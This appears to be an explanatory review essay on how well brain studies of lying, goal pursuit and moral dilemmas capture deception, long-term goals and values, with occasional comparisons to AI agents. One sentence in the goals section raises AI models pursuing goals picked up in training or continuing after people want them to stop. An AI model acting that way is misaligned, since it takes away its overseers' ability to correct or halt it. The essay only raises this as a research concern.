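Lying and selfishness were at least partly separate in participants' behavior. Participants chose the selfish message in 54.6% of rounds when it was a lie and 61.9% in the control game, where it was only a request, so some were willing to be selfish but reluctant to lie. The correlation between how often participants lied and how selfish they were in the control game was 0.28 and not statistically significant.

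### A lie predictor that responds to selfishness

Lee and colleagues trained a predictor, which assigns a weight to each voxel, on the lies and truths of 32 participants. They then tested it on the 33rd, and repeated this so that each participant was tested once. In one test, they averaged each person's scans into one image for lies and one for truths, and the predictor told the two images apart for 26 of the 33 participants (78.8%). This is easier than detecting a lie, because the researchers had already sorted the rounds into lies and truths.

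Single rounds were much harder to classify as lies or truths. Lee and colleagues measured the predictor's performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen truth. The predictor reached 56.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers then applied the same predictor to the control game, where people chose between a selfish and a generous request. It distinguished the two for 69.7% of people (23 of 33), with an AUC of 55.4% on single rounds. Neither figure differed significantly from the corresponding result for lies. The predictor performed at chance when separating lies from selfish requests.

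A sample of 33 is too small to show that the predictor worked equally well in both games. But the predictor clearly responded to selfish choices that involved no lie, so it must have detected something the two games share, such as the player wanting the money, thinking about how the receiver will react, or feeling uneasy about breaking a social norm. Similarly, an AI model whose internal activity tracked who gains from a message could predict brain recordings from the deception game without representing deception.

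### Removing the shared signal

Lee and colleagues tried to repair the predictor by removing whatever it had in common with selfishness. Their formula is

b′ = b − ((C₂·b)/(C₂·C₂)) C₂

where b is the list of voxel weights in the original predictor and b′ is the repaired list. C₂ measures how strongly each voxel's activity varies with selfish choices in the control game. The dot means multiplying the matching entries of two lists and adding up the results.

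The formula subtracts just enough of C₂ from the weights to make C₂·b zero. C₂·b is proportional to the covariance between the predictor's scores and selfish choices in the control game, so when it is zero, the scores have no linear relation to those choices.

Suppose there are only two voxels, with b = (2, 1) and C₂ = (1, 1). Then C₂·b = 2 + 1 = 3 and C₂·C₂ = 1 + 1 = 2, so the formula subtracts 3/2 = 1.5 from each weight, leaving (0.5, −0.5).

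Suppose a selfish request raises activity by 1 in both voxels. The original predictor gives it a score of 3, and the repaired one gives it 0. If a lie raises activity by 2 in the first voxel and 1 in the second, the original predictor gives it a score of 5, and the repaired one gives it 0.5, which is still above zero. The repaired score depends on the difference between the voxels, so anything that affects both equally cancels out.

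The repair can also remove part of the signal of deception. If a lie raised activity by 2 in both voxels, its new score would be 0 and the predictor would miss it. The formula removes any part of deception that selfish requests also involve. For example, senders in both games may think about how the receiver will respond, which deception requires. The repaired predictor can therefore detect only what distinguishes lies from these particular requests, which may be a small part of what deception involves.

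C₂ comes from the training participants and differs somewhat in a new person, so the subtraction tends to remove too little. Lee and colleagues therefore multiply the subtracted term by an adjustable factor, which they expect to be greater than 1.

They also tried three simpler fixes. They removed the voxels that responded most to selfishness, labelled every control round as a truth during training, and statistically removed the control-game choices from the choices in matching rounds of the deception game. These methods reduced the predictor's response to selfishness only by making it worse at detecting lies. When the same voxels carry both signals, removing them also discards the signal for lies.

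### What survived the repair

After the repair, the predictor's scores had almost no correlation with selfish choices in the control game (−0.007). Its AUC for distinguishing lies from truths on single rounds was 56.0%, nearly the same as before.

A correlation near zero could still mean that the study was too small to detect a remaining link, so Lee and colleagues added a harder test, using a set of lies mixed with selfish requests. They compare this to checking a pregnancy test on a sample that includes patients with cancers that produce the same hormone as pregnancy. The test can perform well in the general population and still fail on that sample. On the mixed set, the repaired lie predictor reached an AUC of 53.3%, which was significantly above chance and better than the original predictor or any of the simpler repairs.

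This is the best evidence so far that brain recordings contain information about lying beyond self-interest, but the signal is very weak. The predictor would score a random lie higher than a random selfish request about 53 times in 100.

The brain signal that remains after controlling for selfishness might not be a signal of deception. Lee and colleagues point out that only the deception game required senders to consider whether a message was true, which could explain some of the remaining signal. When lying, senders may also have worried more about how they would appear. A control for selfishness doesn't remove these differences.

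The locations of the signal don't show whether it reflects deception or self-interest. Lee and colleagues report that the superior frontal gyrus still predicted lies after the repair but the left occipital pole, a visual area, no longer did, which would fit the idea that the repair left only higher-level processes. However, their supplementary results show that 64% of the voxels in a larger left occipital cluster still predicted lies, compared with 60% in the left superior frontal cluster. The proportion was higher in the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (80%) and the superior part of the anterior cingulate cortex (77%).

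Another limitation is that the original predictor worked when the researchers measured activity around the button press, but its AUC was only 50.6% when they measured from the start of the round. The signal may therefore carry little information about the earlier stage, when a sender is considering whether to lie.

The game also leaves out much of what makes deception strategic. Each message is a one-off, only a small sum is at stake, and the sender never hears how the receiver reacted. The sender also never has to keep up a lie, because nobody challenges the claim. Lee and colleagues add that participants were given two ready-made messages, so the experimenters decided how they could lie. Outside the laboratory, people can also mislead by leaving something out or by telling the truth.

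### Misleading people with the truth

*Deception through telling the truth?!* (Sutter, 2007) measured how often people mislead others with a true message. The game resembled the deception game above, but each sender played only once. In the version with the strongest temptation, option A gave the sender €5 and the receiver €15, and option B reversed these amounts. After sending a message, senders stated which option they expected the receiver to choose.

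In this version, 59% of senders lied. Another 32% told the truth but expected the receiver to pick the option that was better for the sender. The remaining 9% told the truth and expected the receiver to act on it. Counting false messages gives a deception rate of 59%. Counting every sender who expected the receiver to pick the option that was better for the sender gives 89%, after allowing for rounding and a few unusual cases.

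Some of these senders may have refused to lie on principle and expected the receiver to disbelieve them without wanting that to happen. Sutter therefore repeated the experiment with teams of two or three people and filmed the senders' discussions. Of the 68 sender teams, 52 sent the true message, and 37 of those expected the receivers to choose the option that favoured the senders. In 34 of those 37 teams, members said on film that the truth would earn them more because the receivers would not believe it. The other three teams wanted to avoid lying.

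Teams deceived about as often as individuals overall, but only about a quarter of teams lied, so counting only false statements would make them seem more honest. Sutter found that teams used the truth to mislead more often than individuals did, so the films are weaker evidence about people who play alone.

Lee and colleagues gave senders little reason to mislead by telling the truth, because they told senders that receivers followed 78% of messages. At that rate, with $10 and $7 at stake, a lie would earn the sender $9.34 on average and the truth $7.66. But the researchers did not ask senders what they expected the receiver to do in each round, so they can't rule out that some truthful messages were meant to mislead.

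### Are falsehood and intent separate in the brain?

If intending to mislead and saying something false produce different brain signals, deceptive truths (true statements meant to mislead) should share the first signal with lies but not the second. *The neural basis of deception in strategic interactions* allows this comparison because senders reported their expectations after every message. The right temporo-parietal junction responded more to both deceptive truths and ordinary lies than to plain truths. The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex was also more active during lies than during plain truths, but the researchers did not find this difference when they compared deceptive truths with plain truths.

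*Neural mechanisms of deception in a social context* (Zheltyakova, Kireev and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment and analysed 23 participants. The right temporo-parietal junction again responded to both lies and deceptive truths, which is consistent with a signal of intent. The anterior cingulate cortex responded to deceptive truths but not to lies, the opposite of the earlier result, which does not support reading its activity as a signal of falsehood. Other areas were more active during lies than during deceptive truths, including areas on both sides of the brain that help to control movement. The earlier study did not report that comparison, so this finding still needs a replication.

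The result for the right temporo-parietal junction is therefore the more reliable of the two, but it may not reflect an intent to deceive. One problem is that the 2015 experiment counted a true message as deceptive whenever the sender expected the receiver not to follow it. In 18 of the 90 rounds, however, the same option was better for both players, so a sender who expected to be disbelieved also expected to lose money. Senders still reported this expectation for about 32% of the true messages they sent in those rounds. Some of these were probably honest messages from pessimistic senders.

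Self-interest is another possible explanation, because neither experiment included a game like the selfish requests. Senders lied in 61% of the rounds where their interests conflicted with the receiver's and 25% of the rounds where their interests agreed, so the deceptive rounds more often gave senders a chance to gain at the receiver's expense. As some evidence against this explanation, the researchers found that activity during lies increased with the conflict between the payoffs in the anterior cingulate cortex and parts of the prefrontal cortex, but they did not find this pattern in the temporo-parietal junction.

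Finally, people also think about other minds when they are honest. *Distributed Neural Activity Patterns during Human-to-Human Competition* describes an earlier poker study in which the temporo-parietal junction stood out, among the regions examined, when participants played a person instead of a computer. Zheltyakova and colleagues discuss another study in which the right temporo-parietal junction was more active during lies than truths only when the lie was harmful. They also cite an experiment in which electrical stimulation of this area made people less successful at deceiving. One explanation is that the area helps people judge their own behaviour morally, in which case its activity would reflect moral scruples as much as an intention to deceive.

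A message can be false, misleading or selfish without being all three:

| Message | False | Meant to mislead | Selfish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lie told on instruction | Yes | No | No |
| Selfish request | No | No | Yes |
| Lie told for gain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deceptive truth told for gain | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lie that earns the sender nothing | Yes | Yes | No |

Lee and colleagues compared lies told for gain with selfish requests, which separates deception from self-interest but cannot show whether a brain signal reflects saying something false or intending to deceive. The experiments with deceptive truths can distinguish those two, but they do not separate the intent to deceive from self-interest. The 2015 experiment also included 27 rounds in which the sender earned the same whatever the receiver chose, and senders lied in about a quarter of them. Comparing those lies with profitable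 ones could help isolate self-interest, but the published analysis does not include that comparison.

### Bluffing over sixty rounds

In all these games, a sender could choose each message independently of the others. *Neural signatures of strategic types in a two-person bargaining game* (Bhatt, Lohrenz and colleagues, 2010) studied a game in which players could benefit from building a reputation. *The Functional Architecture of the Brain Underlies Strategic Deception in Impression Management* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2017) later reanalysed the data from the game's 76 buyers and described the rules in full.

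In each of 60 rounds, a computer told the buyer the value of an imaginary object, from 1 to 10. The buyer suggested a price to the seller, who did not know the value, and the seller then set the actual price. If that price was below the object's value, the sale went through. The seller received the price, and the buyer received the value minus the price. Otherwise both got nothing. Neither player learned whether a sale had succeeded, but the seller could see how the buyer's suggestions varied over time.

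The buyers fell into three groups. Thirty-two were "incrementalists", who suggested higher prices for more valuable objects. Twenty-eight were "conservatives", whose suggestions were mostly low and had little to do with the object's value. The remaining 16 were "strategists", who suggested high prices for cheap objects and low prices for valuable ones. National Geographic's *The signature of the bluffing brain* quotes one strategist's explanation to the researchers: "I tried to throw off [the] seller by saying the low things were high."

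The tactic works because a buyer who always suggests low prices looks untrustworthy, while varied suggestions look informative. When an object is worth 2, the buyer can gain at most 1, so they lose very little by suggesting a high price, and doing so makes them seem honest. When an object is worth 9, the buyer suggests 3 and makes a profit of 6 if the seller trusts the suggestion and sets that price. The strategists used their suggestions to create a false belief about the object's value, even though a suggested price is not a statement about the object and so can't be strictly false.

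During this deception, strategists showed more activity than the other groups in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and in the left Brodmann area 10, at the very front of the brain. The conservatives are a rough control for self-interest, since they also tried to keep prices low but did not build up trust. However, buyers chose their own strategies, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Strategists also had to keep reversing the values, and the effort this takes is a confound, as it is in studies of instructed lies.

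*Neural signatures of strategic types in a two-person bargaining game* also reports that activity in the right temporo-parietal junction rose with the expected payoff, but only in strategists. This may be because reasoning about the seller's beliefs matters most when the object is valuable. Still, activity in this area can vary with a deceiver's potential gain, so it can't measure intent separately from self-interest.

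Luo and colleagues tested whether brain data could identify the strategists. A classifier that used the activity of five regions was correct for 78.9% of buyers. One that used estimates of how activity in each region influenced the others was correct for 80.3%, and one that used both kinds of data was correct for 85.5%. But always answering "not a strategist" would also be correct for 78.9%, because 60 of the 76 buyers were not strategists. The AUC, which this kind of guessing does not raise, ranged from 0.68 to 0.78. Even these values may be too high, because the researchers had chosen the five regions from an earlier analysis of the same buyers.

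The classifier also identifies a kind of player rather than a deceptive act. Strategists alternate between building trust and exploiting it. Luo and colleagues wanted to know what happens in the brain when a player switches, but they had too little data to estimate the connections between brain regions separately for high-value and low-value rounds. Their analysis therefore can't distinguish when strategists prepared a deception from when they profited from it.

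## Do short reward tasks capture the pursuit of long-term goals?

The strategists in the bargaining game followed one plan for 60 rounds. In the standard laboratory tasks for studying goals, participants only have to pick one of a few pictures, win or lose a small amount, and start again a few seconds later.

AI agents already work on single assignments for much longer than short reward tasks last. In November 2026, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* described an experiment in which an Anthropic engineer asked the company's Fable 5.2 model to design an operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model worked around the clock for eight days, coordinating more than 1,000 subagents that each handled part of the job. The finished system boots on a laptop.

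Agents still often fail at much shorter jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. These durations are how long the work takes a person, not how long the agent runs. The evaluation group METR makes the same distinction in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. By mid-2026, METR considered its estimates unreliable for tasks above 16 hours.

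The engineer chose the goal of building an operating system, much as experimenters choose the goal in a laboratory task. For alignment, the more worrying goals are those a model picks up in training, or keeps pursuing after people want it to stop. A brain recording would help with these only if the participant was pursuing a comparable goal.

### What separates a goal from a reward, a preference or a habit

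Take a woman whose long-term goal is to become a nurse, and who keeps to it through interruptions, delays and changes of plan.

A reward is an outcome that makes someone more likely to repeat what led to it. A care assistant's pay at the end of a shift is a reward, but it doesn't help her choose which course to apply for. A preference only ranks options, so she might prefer hospitals to offices all her life and never act on it. A habit is a response that a familiar situation triggers because that response has been rewarded before, such as cycling towards the college when she meant to go somewhere else.

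A student might cycle to college every morning out of habit or in pursuit of a long-term goal. The two lead to different behavior when something changes. If the college closes, the habit is useless, but the goal gives her a reason to look for another college. If she spends a year caring for a parent, she can take up the goal again afterwards, even though nothing has rewarded her for it in the meantime. A task that never interrupts people or blocks their way can't distinguish a habit from a goal.

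### Learning from a coin in a box

The simplest reward task is the bandit task, named after the "one-armed bandit", a slot machine. Participants choose repeatedly between options that pay out with unknown probabilities. In *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022) used a version with two boxes. At any time, one box contained a gold coin on 75% of trials and the other was always empty. The boxes swapped roles without warning.

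Researchers usually describe learning in such tasks with two short equations:

δ = r − V

V_new = V + αδ

V is the participant's current estimate of what a box pays, and r is what it has just paid, 1 for a coin and 0 for nothing. The difference between them, δ, is the reward prediction error. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much this error changes the estimate.

Suppose the estimate V is 0.5 and the learning rate α is 0.2. A coin gives a prediction error of 0.5 and raises the estimate to 0.6, while an empty box would lower it to 0.4. If the box contains a coin 75% of the time, the estimate settles around 0.75. The error is then +0.25 for a coin and −0.75 for an empty box, and because coins are three times as common, the errors average to zero.

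Researchers can calculate δ for every trial from a participant's choices and then look for brain activity that rises and falls with it. According to Eckstein and colleagues, earlier studies found activity that varied with prediction errors and estimated values in a network that includes the prefrontal cortex and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. Many researchers link the errors to dopamine, a chemical messenger.

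These signals are among the better-supported links between a mathematical model and the brain, but they can occur without any goal beyond the next payment. In a bandit task, a choice doesn't affect which options the participant faces next, so there is nothing to plan.

### Two choices and a 70/30 chance

Daw and colleagues introduced the two-step task in 2011 to separate planning from simple reinforcement. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* describes its structure. The participant first chooses left or right. Left leads to a pink screen with a probability of 0.7 and otherwise to a blue one. Right usually leads to the blue screen. On the second screen, the participant chooses between two more options, and the chosen option either gives a reward or doesn't. The 70/30 odds stay fixed, but each final option's chance of giving a reward drifts slowly, so participants have to keep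 learning.

Someone who plans can work out what the first choice is worth from what lies beyond it. If the best option on the pink screen pays with a probability of 0.6 and the best one on the blue screen with 0.2, then

Left = 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48

Right = 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.32

and the planner goes left. Now suppose that left leads to blue, the rarer outcome, and the blue option pays. The planner raises the estimate for blue, say from 0.2 to 0.68. Left is then worth 0.62 and right 0.66, so the planner switches to right, because right is the usual way to reach blue.

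Someone who relies on simple reinforcement chose left, got paid, and becomes more likely to choose left again. Researchers call this model-free choice, because it uses no model of which choice leads where, and they call planning model-based. The strategies make different predictions only after a rare transition:

| Previous trial | Model-free choice | Model-based choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usual screen, reward | Repeat | Repeat |
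| Usual screen, no reward | Switch | Switch |
| Rare screen, reward | Repeat | Switch |
| Rare screen, no reward | Switch | Repeat |

Researchers commonly fit a weight between 0 and 1 to each participant's choices, where 1 means pure planning and 0 means pure reinforcement. Most studies have found a mixture of the two.

The task tests one thing that matters for goals, whether people choose an action for where it leads rather than for how it last turned out. However, even choices that match a perfect planner's don't prove that the person looked ahead when choosing. They could have worked out which side to pick earlier, while learning the outcome or resting between trials, and then remembered it.

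Researchers have also used the task to compare brains with AI models. The best-known example is Centaur, a language model trained on records of human choices. But *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) reports that models without that training come close to its results.

### A horizon of seconds

*Risk Factors for Addiction and Their Association with Model-Based Behavioral Control* describes a version of the task in which participants had at most two seconds for each choice and then saw the selected picture for another second and a half. They therefore had to plan about seven seconds ahead. The next trial began after an average pause of two seconds, so all 201 trials took about half an hour.

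Repeating a short task doesn't make it a long one, even if participants pursue a single aim, winning money, for the whole half hour. METR makes the same point about AI agents, describing a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. In the two-step task, participants need to remember little more from one trial to the next than estimates of how well four options pay.

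The aim also comes from the experimenter. In *How Accumulated Real Life Stress Experience and Cognitive Speed Interact*, the instructions emphasised maximising reward, and participants afterwards received a third of their winnings, between €3 and €10. The two-step task gives participants no opportunity to do what someone training for a marathon has to do, which is to choose the goal, turn down evenings out that threaten it, change the training plan after an injury, and perhaps decide after three months that the goal was a mistake.

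The original task also gives people little reason to plan. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that earlier researchers found no financial incentive for planning in it, and that planning pays better in a newer version. A participant who wants money but dislikes mental effort could sensibly stop planning in the original version. Their low score would then be weak evidence of how they pursue something they care about. People do seem to adjust, since Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) report in *When models matter* that the demands of the environment guide which of the two strategies people use.

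### What participants think they are doing

Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, suspected that apparent reinforcement might come from people planning with a mistaken idea of the task. They rewrote the instructions as a story about a magic carpet or a spaceship, which gave a reason for the rare transitions that otherwise look arbitrary. Twenty-one people played the carpet version and 24 played the spaceship version.

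With the fuller instructions, people mostly planned. *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020) reports little, if any, simple model-free influence on their choices. It also shows that an artificial player that only plans can appear to mix both strategies if it has the wrong model of the task.

For example, a participant might go left, land on blue and win. If she wrongly concludes that left now usually leads to blue, she'll go left again to return there. She is planning, but the standard analysis counts her choice as reinforcement because she repeated a rewarded action after a rare transition. An earlier version of the paper, *Humans are primarily model-based and not model-free learners in the two-stage task*, reports evidence that many participants misunderstand the task in important ways.

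The story experiments were small, and a later repeat with 59 people did not find purely model-based behaviour, so it is too early to say that everyone plans once they understand the rules. Choices that look model-free could also have other explanations. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* considers whether people learn to repeat a sequence, such as "left, then top", as a single unit.

Whichever explanation is correct, the brain recordings are difficult to use, because two people with the same ability to plan can get different scores if one understood the instructions better. A researcher who labelled one person's scans "goal-directed" and the other's "habitual" would be labelling a difference in comprehension.

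### Do the scores describe the person or the task?

If a learning rate or a planning score describes how someone pursues goals, it should stay roughly the same when the person moves to another task. Eckstein and colleagues tested this for learning rates and several other parameters, using three tasks that 291 people aged 8 to 30 completed in one session. They fitted the best available model to each task and allowed separate learning rates for rewarded and unrewarded choices. The average rates were very different:

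| Task | What participants had to learn | Rate after a reward | Rate after no reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Butterflies | Which of two flowers each butterfly prefers; correct choices pay 70% of the time, wrong ones 30% | 0.22 | Fixed at 0 |
| Boxes | Which box contains coins, with unannounced swaps | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Buttons | Which of three buttons goes with each picture; correct choices always pay | 0.07 | 0.03 |

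A single reward would raise an estimate of 0.5 to 0.89 in the box task and to 0.54 in the button task. Part of this gap may come from the models, since the button-task model attributes some of the learning to working memory. But the learning rates also suit the tasks. When boxes can swap at any moment, it helps to react quickly to the latest result. The absolute values of the learning rates varied more between tasks than between people doing the same task.

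Decision noise, which measures how often people choose the option that looks worse, changed as well. The usual formula gives the probability of choosing the better-looking option as

1 / (1 + exp(−d/T))

where d is the difference between the two estimated values and T is the noise. T averaged 0.33 for the boxes and 0.095 for the butterflies. If one option looks better by 0.2, and nothing else influences the choice, people would pick it about 65% of the time in the first case and 89% in the second.

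People's rankings may matter more than the absolute numbers, and these were partly consistent across tasks. After accounting for age, people who learned quickly from rewards in the butterfly task also tended to do so in the box and button tasks, but the links were weak (standardised coefficients of 0.13 and 0.23). Learning speed in the box and button tasks was not linked. Decision noise followed the same pattern, with somewhat stronger links between the butterfly and box tasks.

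The rate of learning from missing rewards even changed with age in opposite directions. It rose from childhood into early adulthood in the button task, but fell in the box task, reaching its lowest point at around 13 to 15. A missing reward always means a mistake in the button task, whereas the correct box is empty a quarter of the time, so it is unwise to react strongly to one empty box. Depending on which task they used, a researcher who ran only one could have reported that adolescents become more or less responsive to failure.

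Noisy estimates could produce such disagreements by chance. To test this, Eckstein and colleagues simulated players who had identical parameters in all three tasks and analyzed them the same way. The analysis detected the agreement every time, but real participants showed significantly less agreement for most parameters and pairs of tasks. Estimation error is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result.

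The planning score also has problems with consistency. Shahar, Hauser and colleagues (2019) examined how stable the two-step measures are within a session and over time in *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates in the two-stage decision task*, and extended the usual model to use response times as well as choices. More generally, the meta-analysis *Reinforcement Learning in Patients With Mood and Anxiety Disorders vs Control Individuals* cites recent evidence that parameters may not be stable within a person over time.

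Low reliability limits what a score can predict. The highest expected correlation between two measures is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If a planning score has a reliability of 0.4 and a measure of everyday perseverance 0.8, the two would correlate at only about 0.57 even if the underlying traits were perfectly correlated. A weak correlation with everyday behaviour could therefore mean that the task doesn't capture the construct, or just that it measures each person too imprecisely.

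Researchers have looked for such links mainly in psychiatry, where they connect weak planning in the two-step task with habit formation and compulsive behaviour. Feher da Silva and Hare argue that a simple division into model-free and model-based learning can't explain those connections, because people form many different models of the task. Task scores could also relate to life outside the laboratory because they pick up attention and effort. When Eckstein and colleagues searched for the main ways in which their participants differed, the largest component, with 25% of the variance, reflected general engagement. More accurate people also missed fewer trials and responded faster. This component resembles "decision acuity", a general factor that other researchers extracted from 32 measures in 830 young people and that predicted aspects of their mental health. Even a solid link with symptoms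 doesn't show whether someone will finish a degree or keep a promise to a friend.

### Sticking with a net half full of crab

Some experiments come closer to capturing the pursuit of a goal. Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024), in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, designed a fishing game in which participants earned a reward only when they filled a net. On each trial they saw how much octopus, crab and fish was on offer and took one of the three. A net could hold only one kind of seafood, so anyone who switched lost everything already in it. The offers usually changed gradually but sometimes jumped or collapsed.

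Suppose you have to fill a net with 100 units of one kind of seafood, and yours contains 60 units of crab. The offer of crab has fallen to 5 units a turn, while octopus has risen to 25. If the offers stay the same, finishing the crab takes eight more turns, and throwing it away to start on octopus takes four. Switching is faster, but many people would stay with the crab. Holton and colleagues compared 30 participants with a model that simulates possible future offers and picks the quickest way to fill a net. People kept their goals longer than the model did, and became more reluctant to switch as the net filled up.

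Participants also became less sensitive to better alternatives as they progressed. A collapse in the current offer, which Holton and colleagues call frustration, still affected them more than an attractive new offer, which they call temptation. The researchers thought attention might explain the difference. In a separate session outside the scanner, they flashed the three kinds of seafood on the screen before each fishing trial and asked participants to click where each had appeared. Participants were faster and more accurate at locating the kind they were currently collecting, although this did not affect their earnings. Those with a larger accuracy advantage also tended to hold on to their goals longer (a correlation of 0.50).

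In the scanner, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, increased as the net filled, even between decisions. The more closely this activity tracked a person's progress, the more that person tended to persist too long. The correlation was 0.46, but with only 30 people the plausible range is 0.12 to 0.70.

Holton and colleagues then gave the game to 23 patients with damage to various brain regions. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex was the only region where damage predicted a weaker tendency to persist too long. Patients with this damage filled their nets faster than the other patients and no more slowly than healthy people of the same age, and they didn't choose more randomly. This is stronger evidence than a scan can provide, because it suggests that the region contributes to commitment rather than just tracking it, though only five patients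 had damage there.

In the fishing game, unlike the two-step task, participants work towards a distant reward through unrewarded steps, resist temptation on the way, and sometimes have to decide whether the goal is still worth pursuing. Progress towards the goal brings the reward closer, so activity that tracks progress could partly reflect anticipation of it. Holton and colleagues reduced this problem by including the current value of the goal in their analysis.

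However, the game makes a goal very easy to keep in mind. A bar at the bottom of the screen always shows what is in the net during fishing, and the attention test hid it only briefly. The game also can't test whether people keep a goal while changing how they pursue it, because the only way to fill a net with crab is to take more crab.

When people find their way through a real or simulated city, they may come to a closed street and have to keep the same destination while finding another way there. The experimenter can also vary the distance to the destination separately from the number of possible routes, to help tell which one a brain signal is related to. But the experimenter normally chooses the destination, and the trip lasts minutes. Video games played in the scanner allow longer chains of subgoals, but participants don't have to keep pursuing the goal after the session ends.

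### Can simple learning signals add up to a long pursuit?

A defender of short tasks can reply that biologists learn about human heredity from fruit flies because flies and people share the mechanism, even though they differ in many other ways. Similarly, the brain may pursue long-term goals using the same prediction errors that a bandit task isolates.

The mathematics supports this up to a point. In tasks with several steps, researchers extend the prediction error to

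δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

where V(next) is the estimated value of the situation that a step leads to, and γ, slightly below 1, discounts rewards that are further away. A step can now produce a positive error without paying anything, simply because it leads somewhere better than expected. Passing a first exam is good news for the future nurse even though nobody pays her for it. With repeated experience, value spreads backwards from the final reward to the earliest steps.

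Discounting weakens this over long distances. If the discount factor γ is 0.99 per step, a reward 1,000 steps away keeps only about 0.00004 of its value. But if a person divides the same 1,000 steps into ten stages and discounts once per stage, the reward keeps about 90% of its value. Eckstein and colleagues note that researchers have used models of this kind to explain both problem-solving with several levels and behaviour that extends over time.

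The brain data also fit the idea of shared machinery. In the fishing game, activity in the ventral striatum, a part of the basal ganglia prominent in studies of reward, followed the value of the current goal throughout, while its response to the alternatives faded as the net filled. A 2026 review, *Prefrontal modulation of striatal engagement*, describes the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the ventral striatum as working together when people and other animals select goals. It proposes that feedback between them updates both learning and the representation of the goal.

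Shared anatomy alone is weak evidence, as it was for the regions that respond to lying. The mathematical argument is stronger, because it explains how a distant reward can guide an early step and why subgoals help. It also explains how someone with a model of what leads where can find a new route when the old one is blocked.

Short reward tasks capture little of how people keep a goal through an interruption. The equations used to model these tasks assign value to situations that a person is in or is considering. But a student nurse who has spent a year away from her course has to remember that she wanted to become a nurse, notice an opportunity to resume, and decide that the goal still applies. A bandit task requires none of this because the options are always on the screen.

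The equations also start from r, a reward that someone has already defined. In the laboratory, the experimenter decides that coins or full nets count as reward. People who form a long-term goal decide for themselves what counts as success, and they sometimes change their minds. A participant in the fishing game can give up crab for octopus because octopus fills the net sooner. The nurse might give up nursing because she has come to care more about something else, even if nursing would still bring her exactly what she once expected.

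## Do trolley dilemmas reveal what people value?

If the student nurse gives up nursing because she has come to care more about something else, her values have changed, or at least their order has. A value is a lasting standard that guides a person's choices across situations, even when this means giving something up. Unlike a goal such as finishing a nursing degree, a value such as honesty or looking after her family can't be completed.

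Research on moral decisions has concentrated on a much narrower question than what people value, namely whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save several others. In *Sidetracked by trolleys*, Kahane (2015) suggests that these sacrificial dilemmas became dominant largely because an early, much-publicised brain study used them, and other researchers found it easier to build on that study than to design something new.

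### A value, a judgment and a choice

Suppose a man judges that a colleague was wrong to hide a mistake, and later chooses to report a mistake of his own. Neither the judgment nor the choice is enough to establish that he values honesty. He might condemn the colleague because the cover-up cost customers money, and he might report his own mistake because he expects someone to find it. A researcher could be more confident that he values honesty if he told the truth at work, at home and on his tax return, including when it was to his disadvantage.

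People's moral judgments can differ from their choices even when the dilemma is hypothetical. Tassy, Oullier and colleagues (2013), in *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, gave 240 students 15 moral dilemmas. After each one, the students said whether sacrificing someone would be acceptable and whether they would do it. On average, they called the sacrifice acceptable 43% of the time but said they would do it 51% of the time, so some said they would do what they had just called unacceptable.

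The gap also depended on who would die. When the victim was a stranger, students judged the sacrifice acceptable in 50% of cases and said they would carry it out in 58%. When the victim was a parent, sibling or child, the figures were 38% and 30%. To infer a value from these answers, a researcher has to decide which of the two questions measures it.

### The switch, the footbridge and the scanner

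In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley is heading for five people. You can flip a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge dilemma, you are standing beside a large stranger on a bridge over the track. The only way to save the five is to push him off, so that his body stops the trolley. Most people would flip the switch, but few would push the stranger.

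The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the first trolley case in 1967, while examining whether intending a harm is morally different from merely foreseeing it. Psychologists later used such cases to sort people's answers into two kinds. They called sacrificing one person to save several "utilitarian", after the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare overall, and refusing to do so "deontological", after theories that hold some acts to be wrong even when they would lead to a better result.

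In an early fMRI study published in 2001, Joshua Greene and colleagues scanned people as they read dilemmas and judged whether the proposed action was appropriate. They divided the dilemmas into "personal" ones, which involved direct physical harm, as in the footbridge case, and "impersonal" ones, which involved indirect harm, as in the switch case.

Vives and Caspar (2025) summarise the results in *Rethinking Human Morality in Real-Life Social Contexts*. Impersonal dilemmas led to more utilitarian answers and more activity in brain areas including the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which many studies link to deliberate reasoning. Personal dilemmas led to faster deontological answers and engaged areas linked to emotion. Greene and colleagues concluded that two processes compete: an emotional reaction that makes people refuse to do harm, and slower reasoning that can lead them to accept it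 for the sake of a better outcome. This became known as the dual-process model.

The study had only 18 participants, all undergraduates, and there were problems with the dilemmas. Kahane points out that one of the personal dilemmas was whether it was appropriate to murder an annoying architect. No utilitarian would approve of that, so we can't tell from a refusal whether someone is a utilitarian. Vives and Caspar describe a reanalysis by McGuire and colleagues, who traced the original pattern in response times to a few dilemmas in which participants had rejected the proposed action unusually quickly.

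Later studies dropped the dilemmas on which nearly everyone agreed. Kahane considers this an improvement, but thinks researchers should select dilemmas by their content. Dropping dilemmas because people agree on them also removes the case of a surgeon who could kill one person and use the organs to save five, even though that case contrasts the two theories very clearly.

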